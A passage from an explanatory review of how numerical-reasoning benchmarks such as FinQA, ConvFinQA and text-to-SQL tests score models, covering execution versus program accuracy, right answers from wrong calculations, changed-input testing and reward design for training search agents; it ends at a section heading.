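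Repeated values create the same problem. In the question about non-vested shares, the value per share was 42 in both years, so a model that read the wrong year's figure would write the same program as one that read the right one. Only the four table operations avoid some of this problem, because they take a row name as their argument. Storing a cell address with each number would let a scorer catch these errors in tables, and numbers from the text would need a similar label.

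### Bounds on the share of sound calculations

Together, the two measures can give a range for the share of questions that a model answers with a sound calculation. Each of the model's programs belongs to one of four groups, and each letter stands for that group's share of the questions:

- m: the program matches the reference program
- s: the program is sound but doesn't match
- l: the program is unsound but gives the reference answer by luck
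- f: the program gives any other answer, or doesn't run

Program accuracy is m, the true share of sound calculations is m + s, and execution accuracy is m + s + l. Since no share can be negative:

program accuracy ≤ share of sound calculations ≤ execution accuracy

The gap between execution accuracy and program accuracy is s + l, the valid alternatives plus the lucky errors. The scores alone can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

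*ERBench* (2026) applies the same reasoning to algorithms that try to discover the equation behind a set of data. An algebraic check sometimes misses an equivalent equation, so it gives a lower bound on the true success rate, while a numerical check can accept a wrong equation, so it gives an upper bound. Both checks correctly classified every equivalent and non-equivalent pair in a test set made from physics equations. The numerical check took 0.03 seconds on average and the algebraic check took 2.55 seconds. Execution accuracy is a much weaker numerical check because it runs a program on only one set of inputs, the figures in the report.

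The bounds for FinQA depend on three assumptions: the reference answers and programs are right, a program that matches the reference is always sound, and the scorer accepts the result of every sound program. The mistaken year breaks the second assumption, and the problems with rounding, signs and percentages described in the previous section can break the third.

FinQA also has questions that put the first assumption in doubt. One is about the net change in a company's tax positions in 2014. The table lists an increase of 53,818 and a decrease of 36,528, and FinQANet combined them to get 17,290, which matches the change in the table's balance from 177,947 to 195,237. The reference program also adds 157, giving 17,447. Chen and colleagues count FinQANet's answer as an error because it leaves out interest and penalties. But 157 is the year-end total of interest and penalties, which had fallen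 from 242 a year earlier.

If FinQANet was right, both measures counted a sound calculation as wrong, and they would have counted an unsound one as correct for a system that copied the reference's method. With enough questions like this, the true share of sound calculations could be above the upper bound or below the lower one.

### FinQANet and the experts

FinQANet uses a retriever to pick three sentences or table rows from the report and a generator to write a program from them. Chen and colleagues first reported a program accuracy of 63.52% and an execution accuracy of 65.05%. They later found that a function for turning table rows into text had leaked label information to the retriever. After they fixed it in May 2022, program accuracy was 58.86% and execution accuracy was 61.24%. The other systems' scores fell by similar amounts.

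For comparison, two finance professionals who had not written the questions answered 200 of them and wrote out their steps. Chen and colleagues gave the same task to workers from a general crowdsourcing site. The last column below shows the gap as a share of the answers that passed execution accuracy:

| Who answered | Program accuracy | Execution accuracy | Gap in points | Share of accepted answers |
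|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQANet, first published | 63.52 | 65.05 | 1.53 | 2.4% |
| FinQANet, corrected | 58.86 | 61.24 | 2.38 | 3.9% |
| Finance experts | 87.49 | 91.16 | 3.67 | 4.0% |
| Crowd workers | 48.17 | 50.68 | 2.51 | 5.0% |

Under the three assumptions, the corrected FinQANet used a sound calculation on between 58.86% and 61.24% of the questions, which leaves only about 27 of the 1,147 test questions undecided. The experts clearly did better, since their whole range, 87.49% to 91.16%, is higher.

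The experts also had the largest gap between execution and program accuracy, probably because they know several ways to do a calculation and don't always choose the annotator's. Their agreement with each other supports this explanation, at 92.65% for execution accuracy and 86.76% for program accuracy. Guessing is an unlikely cause, because finance professionals would have had to guess more often than a 2021 neural network.

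FinQANet, on the other hand, learned from thousands of reference programs, so it picked up the annotators' habits as well as the finance. A small gap can mean only that a system writes programs in the style of the reference. After the correction, the gaps of FinQANet and the experts are almost equal as a share of accepted answers, but they may not contain the same mix of lucky answers and valid alternative programs.

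In FinQANet's original results, the gap between execution accuracy and program accuracy was widest on questions that needed both the table and the text, at 45.99% and 42.34% respectively. On questions with three or more steps, both scores were 31.65%, so every program that reached the reference answer also matched the reference program. Under the assumptions, this means that none reached it by luck or through a valid alternative program, though these questions are a small part of the test.

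The ranges also help in comparing systems. In the original results, FinQANet scored between 55.52% and 57.43% with the language model BERT-large as its encoder, and between 58.38% and 60.10% with RoBERTa-base. The ranges don't overlap, so if the assumptions hold, the RoBERTa-base version produced sound programs more often on these questions. With FinBERT, a model trained on financial text, the range was 51.71% to 53.71%, and with BERT-base it was 53.52% to 54.95%. These ranges overlap slightly, so either version could have produced sound programs more often. Chance adds more uncertainty, because a score near 55% on 1,147 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

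### From ConvFinQA to the 2026 results

In *CONVFINQA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) turned FinQA's questions into 3,892 conversations in which later questions can depend on earlier ones. In one conversation, the user asks for a company's share-based compensation cost, then for the related tax benefit, then for "the sum of both", and finally for the change in that sum from the year before. The reference program for the last question has to include the earlier steps: add(18.1, −6.3), add(14.6, −5.2), subtract(#0, #1), which gives 2.4.

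The test kept FinQA's two measures, and the gap between them was again wider for the experts than for the trained system. FinQANet scored 68.24% on program accuracy and 68.90% on execution accuracy, a gap of 0.66 points. The experts scored 86.34% and 89.44%, a gap of 3.10 points. Some of the questions only require finding a number in the report, so few alternative programs are possible.

Later systems moved away from FinQA's notation. Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, had the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 reason in prose or write Python. They report an execution accuracy of 76.81% on all 1,147 FinQA test questions, with a 1% tolerance. This score isn't directly comparable with FinQANet's 61.24%. Their system had the harder task of finding its evidence among 52,847 passages, while FinQANet started with the right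 report page, but the 1% tolerance probably accepted more answers.

The meaning of "execution accuracy" has also changed. In the original ConvFinQA paper, it applied to single questions. For the same dataset, Shu and colleagues count a conversation as correct only if every answer in it is right, and report the share of correct single answers separately as "turn-level accuracy". The two execution accuracy scores are therefore not directly comparable.

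Cho and colleagues report results for fine-tuned and general models on 780 FinQA test questions that need only the table. They chose questions for which they could automatically generate an operation sketch, a hint that gives the form of the calculation without its numbers. For a percentage change in operating cash flow, the sketch is (Operating Cash Flow − Operating Cash Flow) / Operating Cash Flow. The model still has to find the two values and put them in the right order.

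Their method, TaNOS, first trains a model on automatically generated programs and questions in which arbitrary words replace the table headings, and then on FinQA, with sketches throughout. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model and with three leading general models of 2025. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Execution accuracy, no sketch | Execution accuracy, with sketch | Strict program accuracy, with sketch |
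|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 72.18 | 73.97 | 69.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TaNOS | 41.03 | 85.38 | 83.46 |
| GPT-5 | 71.28 | 77.82 | not measured |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.97 | 76.79 | not measured |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.00 | 76.41 | not measured |

With sketches, the small TaNOS model beat GPT-5 by almost 8 points. Without them, it lost more than half of its accuracy and fell 30 points behind. Cho and colleagues argue that a sketch is a mild requirement because a user who asks a numerical question usually has some idea of the calculation. That seems fair for a percentage change, but less so for a question that tests whether the model knows how to calculate return on equity. The fine-tuned models had also trained on 3,944 FinQA questions of the same kind, while the general models had only an instruction and the question with its context.

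Sketches affect program accuracy directly, because they give the model the reference program's operations in order. A model that follows the sketch will tend to choose the annotator's program over a valid alternative. When Cho and colleagues had GPT-5 reword the sketches, the TaNOS model's program accuracy fell from 83.46% to 75.90% and its execution accuracy from 85.38% to 78.97%. The gap between the two metrics grew from 1.9 points to 3.1. The looser wording may have led to more correct programs that differed from the reference, or to more wrong programs that happened to produce the right answer.

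Strict matching still gives a lower bound on the share of sound calculations, since a program identical to a sound reference is also sound. But the bound is looser than FinQA's, so the gaps in this table can't be compared with those in the previous one.

### Free-form Python and prose

The three general models have no program accuracy because Cho and colleagues asked them for the exact number and no explanation. Their "execution accuracy" is therefore the share of final numbers that the scorer accepted. In 2021, Chen and colleagues trained a version of their system to produce the answer directly, and it got 0.30% of the questions right. General models can now skip the program and still reach 70% or more on the table-only questions, which removes one practical reason for using FinQA's notation.

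A prose explanation gives the evaluator more information than an answer alone, but someone has to translate it into a program before comparing it with the reference. If another language model does the translation, it may repair a faulty step or introduce a new one, so the score depends on the translator as well as the model under test.

FinQA's official scoring code can't read Python, even though Python looks closer to FinQA's notation, because the code takes a list of FinQA operations and arguments. String matching doesn't work either, because correct Python programs for the same question can be written so differently. Shu and colleagues report program accuracy and define it as a match with the reference program, but that definition doesn't specify how to match Python to FinQA's notation.

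Comparing what the programs do is hard because a Python program for one finance question usually has the figures written into it and takes no input. It can produce only one result, so checking whether two such programs behave alike means checking whether they give the same answer, which is what execution accuracy already measures.

To test the method, the evaluator has to turn the data into inputs that can vary, and so must decide which numbers are data and which belong to the method. In a growth calculation, 5,829 and 5,735 are data, while the 100 that converts the result to a percentage is part of the method. The number 12 could be a figure from the table or the number of months in a year. FinQA's notation does mark which numbers are constants, although its equivalence test then replaces them with symbols.

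Even with the inputs identified, no procedure can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike, so tools can only approximate the answer. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) groups a model's candidate Python programs by behavior. It uses CrossHair, which searches for an input on which two programs differ, with a limit of 15 seconds for each condition it checks. If CrossHair finds none, the method treats the programs as equivalent.

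This check errs in the opposite direction from the SymPy check in *Putnam-AXIOM*, where the scorer rejects an answer if SymPy runs out of time. If CrossHair runs out of time, two different programs can end up in the same group. A program accuracy built on CrossHair could therefore accept unsound programs and would no longer be a safe lower bound. Many finance calculations are only a few lines of arithmetic, so the search would probably succeed on most of them, but an evaluator should report how often it ran out of time.

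Without a usable program accuracy, an evaluator has only execution accuracy, which gives an upper bound on how often the model reasons correctly but little information about why answers are wrong. When the Lean programs in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* ran but returned a wrong number, an evaluator couldn't tell from the score whether the model had misread the relations in the problem or had understood them and written a wrong computation.

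An evaluator who wants both bounds for a general model can ask it to answer in FinQA's notation, with the ten operations and a few examples in the prompt, and score the output with the official code. But the model may know the finance and still be marked wrong on program accuracy for writing 1400 where the annotator wrote multiply(1.4, const_1000), a convention that a model fine-tuned on FinQA will have learned. Differences in program accuracy between the two models would partly reflect familiarity with the notation, so execution accuracy gives a fairer comparison.

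## Detecting right answers from wrong calculations

Execution accuracy counts every spurious program as a success. How much this inflates the score depends on how often a wrong calculation produces the right answer, which varies a lot with the kind of question.

### How a wrong calculation reaches the right answer

A wrong program is most likely to reach the right answer by luck when a question has few possible answers. FinQA's "greater" operation returns only yes or no, so a program that compares two irrelevant figures will be right about half the time. The same happens when the task is to decide whether a sentence about an image is true or false. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021) shows one such sentence with four candidate programs. All four return the right answer, True, but only one expresses what the sentence means.

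Coincidences in the data can also let a wrong program reach the right answer. *From Language to Programs* (2017) uses a test in which a program has to carry out instructions about people in a scene. One instruction mentions the man in the yellow hat, but a spurious program identifies him by his red shirt. It moves the right man, but would fail in a scene where somebody else wore the red shirt. Many such errors are possible, since one part of the test allows more than 10<sup>15</sup> well-formed programs. In a financial table, the equivalent coincidence is a figure that appears in two cells.

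Some operations also hide earlier mistakes. *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates reasoning problems from made-up facts and rules, and some of the rules take the minimum or maximum of two expressions. If a rule takes the smaller of 5 and 3 × 4 + 2, the right calculation compares 5 with 14 and returns 5. A model that multiplies by 4 instead of 3 compares 5 with 18 and also returns 5. The mistake would change the answer only if the first number were greater than 14. FinQA's table-max and table-min operations can hide a misread cell in the same way, as long as that cell isn't the largest or smallest in its row.

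Rounding can hide small omissions. If a credit facility of $945.5 million is part of a $1,400 million total, its share is 67.5%. A program that leaves a $2 million item out of the total gets 67.6%, and both round to 68%. A growth rate calculated by dividing the change by the wrong year's figure can be marked correct for the same reason.

### The share-value question with a changed price

In the FinQA question about non-vested shares, the number of shares fell from 762 to 713 while the value per share stayed at 42. The full calculation of the change in total value is:

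(713 × 42 − 762 × 42) ÷ (762 × 42) = (29,946 − 32,004) ÷ 32,004 = −6.43%

A shortcut that ignores the value per share gives (713 − 762) ÷ 762, which is also −6.43%, so checking the answer cannot distinguish the two calculations. Changing the second year's value per share from 42 to 45 distinguishes them, because the second total becomes 713 × 45 = 32,085, slightly more than the first, while the shortcut still gives −6.43%.

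| Value per share, first and second year | Full calculation | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 42 and 42 (the real report) | −6.43% | −6.43% |
| 45 and 45 | −6.43% | −6.43% |
| 42 and 45 | +0.25% | −6.43% |

(The shortcut is a hypothetical answer. Chen and colleagues print what their system FinQANet really wrote, which was subtract(713, 42), divide(#0, 42). That gives about 16, so execution accuracy caught it.)

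Marking the shortcut wrong because of the last row may be unfair, since a solver could have cancelled the equal values on purpose. The middle row shows that the shortcut works for any equal values, and the question covers only that case.

Whether rerunning the program on a changed table is unfair depends on what the score is for. If an analyst will run the same program on next year's report, the shortcut is a bug even if there was a good reason for it. If the score is meant to show whether the model understood this question, rerunning the old program is unfair. The evaluator can instead change the table and ask the model the question again. A model that cancelled the values on purpose should then write the full formula, while one that overlooked them will probably overlook them again. This requires another model call, and a model that samples its answers may change its program by chance,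 so one repetition is weak evidence.

Retesting a model on a question is easier when the test comes with a program that generates new versions. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* draws new numbers while keeping the operators and their order fixed, and it avoids subtractions that would give negative results. It also has a language model reword each version, so a model could fail a new version because of the wording. Changing only the numbers would isolate their effect.

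### From one example to a test

The procedure for rerunning a program has four steps:

1. Link each number in the reference program and in the model's program to the place in the report it came from, and mark the constants that belong to the method.
2. Change the linked numbers, making sure that values which happened to be equal are now different.
3. Run both programs on the new numbers and compare the results.
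4. Read the programs that disagree, because the reference program may be the faulty one.

Rerunning each program with a changed input correctly sorts the credit-line answers from the previous section, which neither execution accuracy nor program accuracy did. The reference program is subtract(746, 554). If the available amount changes from 554 to 600, the reference program gives 146. So does the roundabout program, which finds the share drawn and multiplies it by the total. The program that adds two unrelated amounts still gives 192, so it fails.

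For programs that only add, subtract, multiply and divide, randomly changing all the inputs once is almost always enough to detect a wrong calculation. The difference between two such formulas is one polynomial divided by another. Unless the formulas are equivalent, that difference is zero only for special combinations of inputs, which a random draw will almost never produce. A formula such as a ÷ b − 1 still matches (a − b) ÷ b, because the two are equal for every valid input.

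A wrong formula can still give an answer within the tolerance, so the changes should be large. Dividing by the wrong year's value can pass when growth is small, but when growth is 50%, it gives 33% and fails.

Yes/no questions need more changes to the input, because a wrong program has an even chance of giving the right answer each time. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) pairs each sentence with four images and accepts a program only if it is right about all four. This cuts the chance of passing by luck from 1/2 to 1/16. That figure assumes the four results are independent and each has an even chance of being right, which is optimistic for many wrong programs. For example, a program that compares revenue when the question is about profit will do better than chance however many companies it is tested on, because companies with more revenue often have more profit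 too.

Linking the numbers is the laborious part. The value 42 appears twice in the share table, so a bare 42 in a program could refer to either cell. An evaluator can avoid most of this work by giving the model the table as a data structure and requiring its Python program to read the figures from it. The evaluator then tests the program by editing the table and running the program again. Figures in the report's paragraphs need their own names, and a program that hard-codes a figure instead of reading it will fail the test even if its formula is sound.

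The new numbers also have to preserve the relations between cells. Suppose a table lists costs by department and a total. One program adds up the departments and another reads the total, and both are correct. If the test changes one department's cost but not the total, the two programs give different answers and the test rejects a correct program.

In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) tested programs on changed inputs without any reference program. They generated fictitious tables and paid crowd workers to answer the question on each one. A candidate program had to match the workers' answers on the new tables as well as the stored answer on the real one. This ruled out 92.1% of the spurious candidates for questions about Wikipedia tables. The candidates came from a computer search, so the figure doesn't show how often a model's own accepted answers are spurious.

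*Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) describes a method that also needs no human reviewers and takes less work. It compares the results of many candidate programs and treats those that deviate strongly from the rest as probably spurious. This depends on most candidates being sound. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the method will flag the sound program instead.

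### What researchers measured on database queries

The best measurements of this problem come from text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The usual measure there is also called execution accuracy. It compares the results of running the model's query and the reference query on one database.

Execution accuracy accepts many wrong queries when the test database has little variety. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a question about employees who earn more than $50,000. A query that leaves out the salary condition still passes if everybody in the database earns more than that. Empty results are worse, because two unrelated queries can both return nothing. Execution accuracy can also reject useful queries, such as those whose output differs only in ways that don't matter to the user.

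Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, replaced the single database with a set of databases designed to expose differences. They worked with the 1,034 questions on 20 database designs in the development set of Spider, a widely used test.

The method starts by making small changes to the reference query. If the reference selects people aged 34 or over whose name contains "Alice", one variant selects people over 34, another replaces 34 with 33, another replaces "Alice" with "Bob", and another drops a condition. Each query had 94 variants on average. A set of databases can distinguish all of them from the reference only if it includes people who are younger than 34, exactly 34 and older than 34, among other things.

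A program then generates 1,000 random databases for each design, adding values from the reference query and close variants of those values, such as 35 or "aAlicegg". It keeps a database only if the reference query and a variant of that query return different results on it, and no database kept so far had distinguished the two. This left an average of 42 databases per question. The model's query passes if it returns the same result as the reference query on all of them.

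Running the queries on the original Spider databases distinguished 95% of the variants from the reference query, while running them on the 1,000 random databases distinguished more than 99%. Most of the variants that the random databases didn't distinguish were equivalent to the reference. For example, selecting groups with a count other than 1 is the same as selecting groups with a count above 1, because a group can't be empty.

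Zhong and colleagues applied the method to 21 systems and used its verdicts to find the errors of two older measures. One was execution accuracy on the original database. The other was exact set match, which compares the clauses of the two queries regardless of their order and so resembles program accuracy. The table gives averages over the 21 systems as a percentage of all queries, with the worst system in brackets:

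| Difficulty of the query | Wrongly accepted by one database | Wrongly rejected by exact set match |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.6 (6.0) | 2.2 (7.2) |
| Medium | 5.9 (8.2) | 1.9 (8.0) |
| Hard | 8.0 (10.3) | 4.4 (12.1) |
| Extra hard | 11.0 (17.6) | 3.2 (8.2) |
| All | 6.5 (9.0) | 2.6 (8.1) |

These rates are shares of all queries, so false positives make up a larger share of accepted queries. For a system with an execution accuracy of 65%, a false positive rate of 6.5% means that one accepted query in ten is wrong. The rate also triples from easy to extra hard queries, which suggests that the problem grows as tests get harder.

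The figures in the middle column are probably too low, because the new method can still accept a wrong query. It can't reject a query equivalent to the reference, since equivalent queries return the same result on every database. Spider's official measure ignored constants, so Zhong and colleagues also inserted the reference query's constants into the model's queries. As a result, filtering on the wrong year didn't count as an error.

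To check for wrongly accepted queries, they read 100 that their method had accepted and exact set match had rejected. All 100 were equivalent to the reference. In one case, the reference query sorted dates from latest to earliest and took the first, while the model's query selected the maximum date. This is good evidence, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Execution accuracy on one database mostly ranked the systems correctly. Its Kendall correlation with the new measure was 0.98 over all questions, but only 0.82 on the extra hard ones. Four systems scored below at least four others on the extra hard questions when tested on the single database, but above them on the new measure.

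The full set of databases is practical to build and run. Creating it took about a week on 16 processors, and running all the reference queries takes 75 minutes on one processor, compared with just over a minute on the original databases. A single database from the random generator would have given the same verdicts as the full set on all 21 systems. Zhong and colleagues still recommend the full set, since one database can't separate all the variants. But the agreement on those 21 systems suggests that one well-chosen change of inputs catches most spurious programs, and a financial evaluator could start with that.

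Random data can also be unrealistic. In a database of basketball results, "team A won" and "team A scored more points" mean the same thing, but a random generator can produce a game that team A won with fewer points, which makes a sensible query fail. The example of the departments and the total has the same problem. The remedy is to write such rules into the generator.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

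Random generation may miss a difference that appears only in rare cases. If one query asks for dogs younger than the average age and another also includes dogs of exactly the average age, their results differ only on a database that contains a dog of exactly that age. Formal verification looks for such a difference by reasoning about the two queries instead of testing them on random databases. As with Python programs, no method can settle whether two queries are equivalent for every pair, and the older tools that Zhong and colleagues discuss could not handle sorting or comparisons of decimal numbers.

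*SpotIt* (2025) applies this kind of search to BIRD, another text-to-SQL test. For a question about a person's date of birth, the reference query and the model's query both return 28 August 1989 on BIRD's own database, but SpotIt found a database on which their results differ. For another question, about how many male patients with Behçet's disease met certain conditions, both queries return 2, a count small enough to be easy to reach by accident.

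If two queries return different results on some database, they are not equivalent, but the model's query isn't necessarily wrong. *SpotIt* lists three possible explanations: the question is ambiguous and both queries are reasonable, the reference query is wrong, or the model's query is wrong. Counting every such pair as a model error would therefore replace some false positives with false negatives, so someone has to read at least a sample of the pairs.

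All these methods need a reference query and a database on which the evaluator can rerun queries. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that real users' questions come without a reference query and that a company's databases may keep changing. Queries on streaming data, which arrives continuously, are even harder to evaluate. *FlinkEval* (2026), which tests such queries, does not report execution accuracy because a fair comparison would have to replay the same stream to both queries over the same period. It uses model graders that see both queries and their output. Two graders judge each query, and a third settles disagreements.

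Graders also make errors on this task. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a set of 234 cases for calibrating a grader. In 148 of them (63%), the grader in use had rejected a query that the consensus verdict accepted. The set was probably not a random sample, so this isn't the grader's general error rate. But the cases show that a grader can reject many correct queries. Execution accuracy on one database mainly errs by accepting wrong queries instead.

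### Right answers from faulty programs in GeoScope

In *GeoScope*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked by hand programs written to answer questions about large aerial images, such as how many trucks are in a particular car park. A small language model writes each program from the question alone. The program chooses which part of the image to examine, and a vision model counts or locates the objects there.

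The researchers wrote their own programs for 150 questions and judged whether each generated program expressed every condition in its question, without looking at the answer. On a simple counting task, where the image has a red circle around the area, all 30 programs were acceptable. The other two tasks had 60 programs each. The counts of right answers below follow from the published percentages:

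| Task | Acceptable programs | Right answers from them | Unacceptable programs | Right answers from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 27 | 11 (41%) | 33 | 14 (42%) |
| Spatial relations | 34 | 15 (44%) | 26 | 10 (38%) |

Of the 50 right answers on these two tasks, 24 came from programs that left something out or added something. The answers gave almost no information about whether a program was acceptable, but groups this small could easily hide a real difference of 20 points.

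Of the 33 unacceptable counting programs, 16 simplified the location by dropping the place and keeping only the part of the image, so that "the parking lot in the lower right" became "the lower right". The simpler program still gives the right count if all the cars in that corner are in the parking lot. This resembles the share-value shortcut, except that the program's author never saw the image and so could not have known that the simplification was safe.

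Other right answers were clearly luck. One question asked about red cars in a car park next to a basketball court. The system found no such car park, dropped the condition, and counted the red cars in a car park at the other end of the image. Answer options make such luck more likely because the system picks one even when its count matches none of them. In one case, it counted 2 and chose 3.

Deng and colleagues also ran their own programs in place of the generated ones on 30 test questions per task. The number of right answers stayed at 19 and 11 on the two counting tasks and rose from 11 to 13 on spatial relations. The vision model's errors limited the score more than errors in the programs did. Sound programs often received wrong counts, which brought their success rate closer to that of the faulty programs. A financial calculator given the right figures doesn't make such errors, so these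 percentages are weak evidence about FinQA.

### Scoring each step

An evaluator can also compare a model's intermediate results with those of a reference solution. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) provides 2,900 questions for this, ten from each of 290 templates on 58 financial topics. Each template has a question with adjustable numbers and a Python solution that computes every step.

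Their measure, ChainEval, first compares pairs of steps. A pair scores 0 unless the two results are within 5% of each other. If they are, the score is the similarity of the wording, from 0 to 1, according to a language model that turns sentences into numerical representations. An alignment method then pairs up the two solutions in order, allowing one step to match several, and averages the scores. The final formula is:

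ChainEval = 0.9 × alignment score + 0.1 × final answer score

The final answer score is 1 if the answer is within 5% of the reference and 0 otherwise.

The reference solution to the share-value question has four results: 32,004, 29,946, −2,058 and −6.43%. The shortcut has two, −49 and −6.43%, and only −6.43% matches. Suppose the wording of the matching steps has a similarity of 0.8. The best alignment has four pairs, three of which score 0, so the alignment score is 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2. The ChainEval score is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. A solution that matched all four results, with the same similarity at every step, would score 0.82.

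The measure therefore detects the shortcut, but it gives the same 0.28 to an analyst who deliberately cancelled the equal values. It also deducts marks from a perfect solution because of its wording. The 5% tolerance is also generous. Xie and colleagues chose it because auditors generally treat smaller deviations as immaterial, but a deviation that is immaterial to a company's accounts can still come from the wrong formula. For example, a growth rate calculated by dividing by the wrong year's value passes whenever growth is below about 5%.

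To validate ChainEval, financial experts rated 100 answers from five models. Xie and colleagues then chose the version of the measure that correlated best with the ratings of the reasoning. They also used human ratings to set the weight of 0.1, so the measure may agree somewhat less with ratings of new answers.

ChainEval does not estimate the percentage of answers that are sound. GPT-4.1 got 84.7% of the final answers right and had a ChainEval score of 65.3, while Llama 3.1 8B got only 32.7% right but scored 54.0. If ChainEval were the percentage of sound answers, subtracting it from the percentage of right answers would give the percentage that were lucky. This would be 19.4% for GPT-4.1 but −21.3% for Llama, which is impossible.

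Formatting can distort step scores too. The scorer looks for labels such as "Step 1:", and the models could write at most 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 got 29.0% of the final answers right, while DeepSeek-V3.1 got 84.3%. Differences in financial knowledge are unlikely to explain a gap that large. R1 writes long reasoning before it answers, so it probably reached the token limit or didn't label its steps.

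Liu and colleagues measure process accuracy by having a small language model, Qwen3-8B, extract the steps from an answer and comparing them with the reference reasoning. Llama 3.2 1B answered 6.5% of the questions correctly on average, but its process accuracy was 0.35%. On the easiest questions, Llama 3.2 3B answered 33.2% correctly, with a process accuracy of 4.1%. Guessing must explain some of the gap between the two measures, and a small model's failure to summarise its steps clearly may explain some as well.

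LogiNumSynth's scoring rules count reasoning as correct if it reaches the right answer by a different route from the reference solution. This gives credit to valid alternatives, which ChainEval penalises, but it could also give credit to right answers reached by luck, which a process score is meant to detect.

A program's structure can be checked without a reference solution. *MoCA-Agent* (Abdallah, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks its own financial programs before answering. It tests, for example, whether a program for a ratio contains a division and whether a program multiplies a percentage by 100 without reason. The whole system needs six to ten model calls per question and costs about five times as much as writing a program once. It scored 78.3% on FinQA, and 74.5% without the step that repairs faulty programs. The share-value shortcut would probably pass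 such checks, because it uses two figures from the table and contains a subtraction and a division.

### Having people read the programs

A person reading a program can recognise a valid shortcut, but none of the automatic methods can do so reliably. Chen and colleagues paid finance professionals about $2 for each FinQA question they answered with the steps written out. At that rate, reviewing all 1,147 test questions would cost about $2,300. Reading a program should take less time than writing one, but the evaluator has to pay for a new review of every system.

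Experts also make mistakes. Those in the FinQA study reached an execution accuracy of about 91%. Some of the remaining 9% came from faulty reference answers, but some must have been the experts' own errors. A reviewer who already knows that a program gave the right answer may judge it too leniently. Deng and colleagues avoided this by judging the programs without looking at the answers.

The cheapest approach is to test programs automatically on changed inputs, then have people read only those that gave the right answer on the real data but disagreed with the reference on the changed data. For the corrected version of FinQANet, program accuracy left only about 27 accepted answers in doubt, which an expert could review for around $54. For a general model writing Python, the first round of sorting would have to use changed inputs instead.

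### How large the problem is for financial questions

Among these studies, the only direct limit on how often wrong calculations give right answers to financial questions is the 2.4-point gap between FinQANet's execution accuracy and its program accuracy. FinQANet is a 2021 system that learned to imitate the annotators' programs, so the gap is weak evidence about general models.

Recent scores from general models, including MoCA-Agent's 78.3%, come without a count of right answers produced by wrong programs, so nobody can tell from the scores alone how much they are overstated.

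FINCHAIN offers indirect evidence that right answers from wrong calculations may be uncommon. Experts rated the reasoning and the final answer of each of 100 responses separately, and the two ratings had a Spearman correlation above 0.94, so few right answers must have had bad reasoning. But the questions came from templates, so there was no report to search and little chance of picking up a repeated value or one from the wrong year.

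Right answers from wrong calculations are more common in other tasks, at 6.5% of all queries for SQL and 24 of 50 right answers for GeoScope. Coincidental matches are easier in both tasks than in FinQA because of empty results, small counts or a short list of options. A wrong formula rarely reproduces a financial answer to three or four digits. The rate for a general model on FinQA is therefore probably a few percent of all questions, and higher on yes/no questions and on tables with repeated values. This estimate is inferred from these comparisons, and a single rerun with changed inputs would measure the rate directly.

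## What happens when a model is trained on the score

Developers also use scoring rules to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training uses that score as the reward, making high-scoring attempts more likely. A flaw in the scoring rule therefore affects the model as well as the reported result, because training reinforces any behaviour that scores higher than it should.

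The experiments below train search agents, which are language models that can query a search engine, read the results and search again before answering. The experiments' results differ on whether exact match or token F1 is the better reward.

### Five attempts at one question

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with one another. For each attempt it calculates:

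advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt at a question gets the same reward, none differs from the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, give the example of a question about where the father of the singer Clara Novello was born. The reference answer is "London, England". Here are five made-up attempts:

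| Attempt | Right? | EM | EM minus average | F1 | F1 minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.35 |
| London, United Kingdom | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | +0.09 |
| Manchester, England | No | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.19 |
| Nice, France | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.31 |
| (no answer) | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.31 |

With exact match, the model learns nothing here, although two of its attempts were right. F1 pushes it towards "London" and away from "Nice, France", but also towards "Manchester, England", and more strongly than towards "London, United Kingdom". A good model grader would accept the two right answers and reject the rest, but it too would give no signal on a question where all five attempts were wrong.

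Questions on which every attempt fails are common when a model is weak. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters, using five attempts per question. Early in training, just under 5% of its attempts were exact matches. If the attempts were independent and all questions equally hard, all five would fail on about 79% of questions. Differences in difficulty make the true share higher. Under the same assumptions, sixteen attempts would all fail on about 47% of questions, so making more attempts is an alternative to changing the reward, though it takes more computation.

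Another remedy is to select training questions by difficulty. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, had a model attempt each candidate question 256 times before training. They kept those it answered correctly between 2.5% and 50% of the time, with an upper limit of 10% for questions from a harder source. This left 5,512 questions on which a group of attempts had a reasonable chance of earning different rewards.

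### A small agent trained with three rewards

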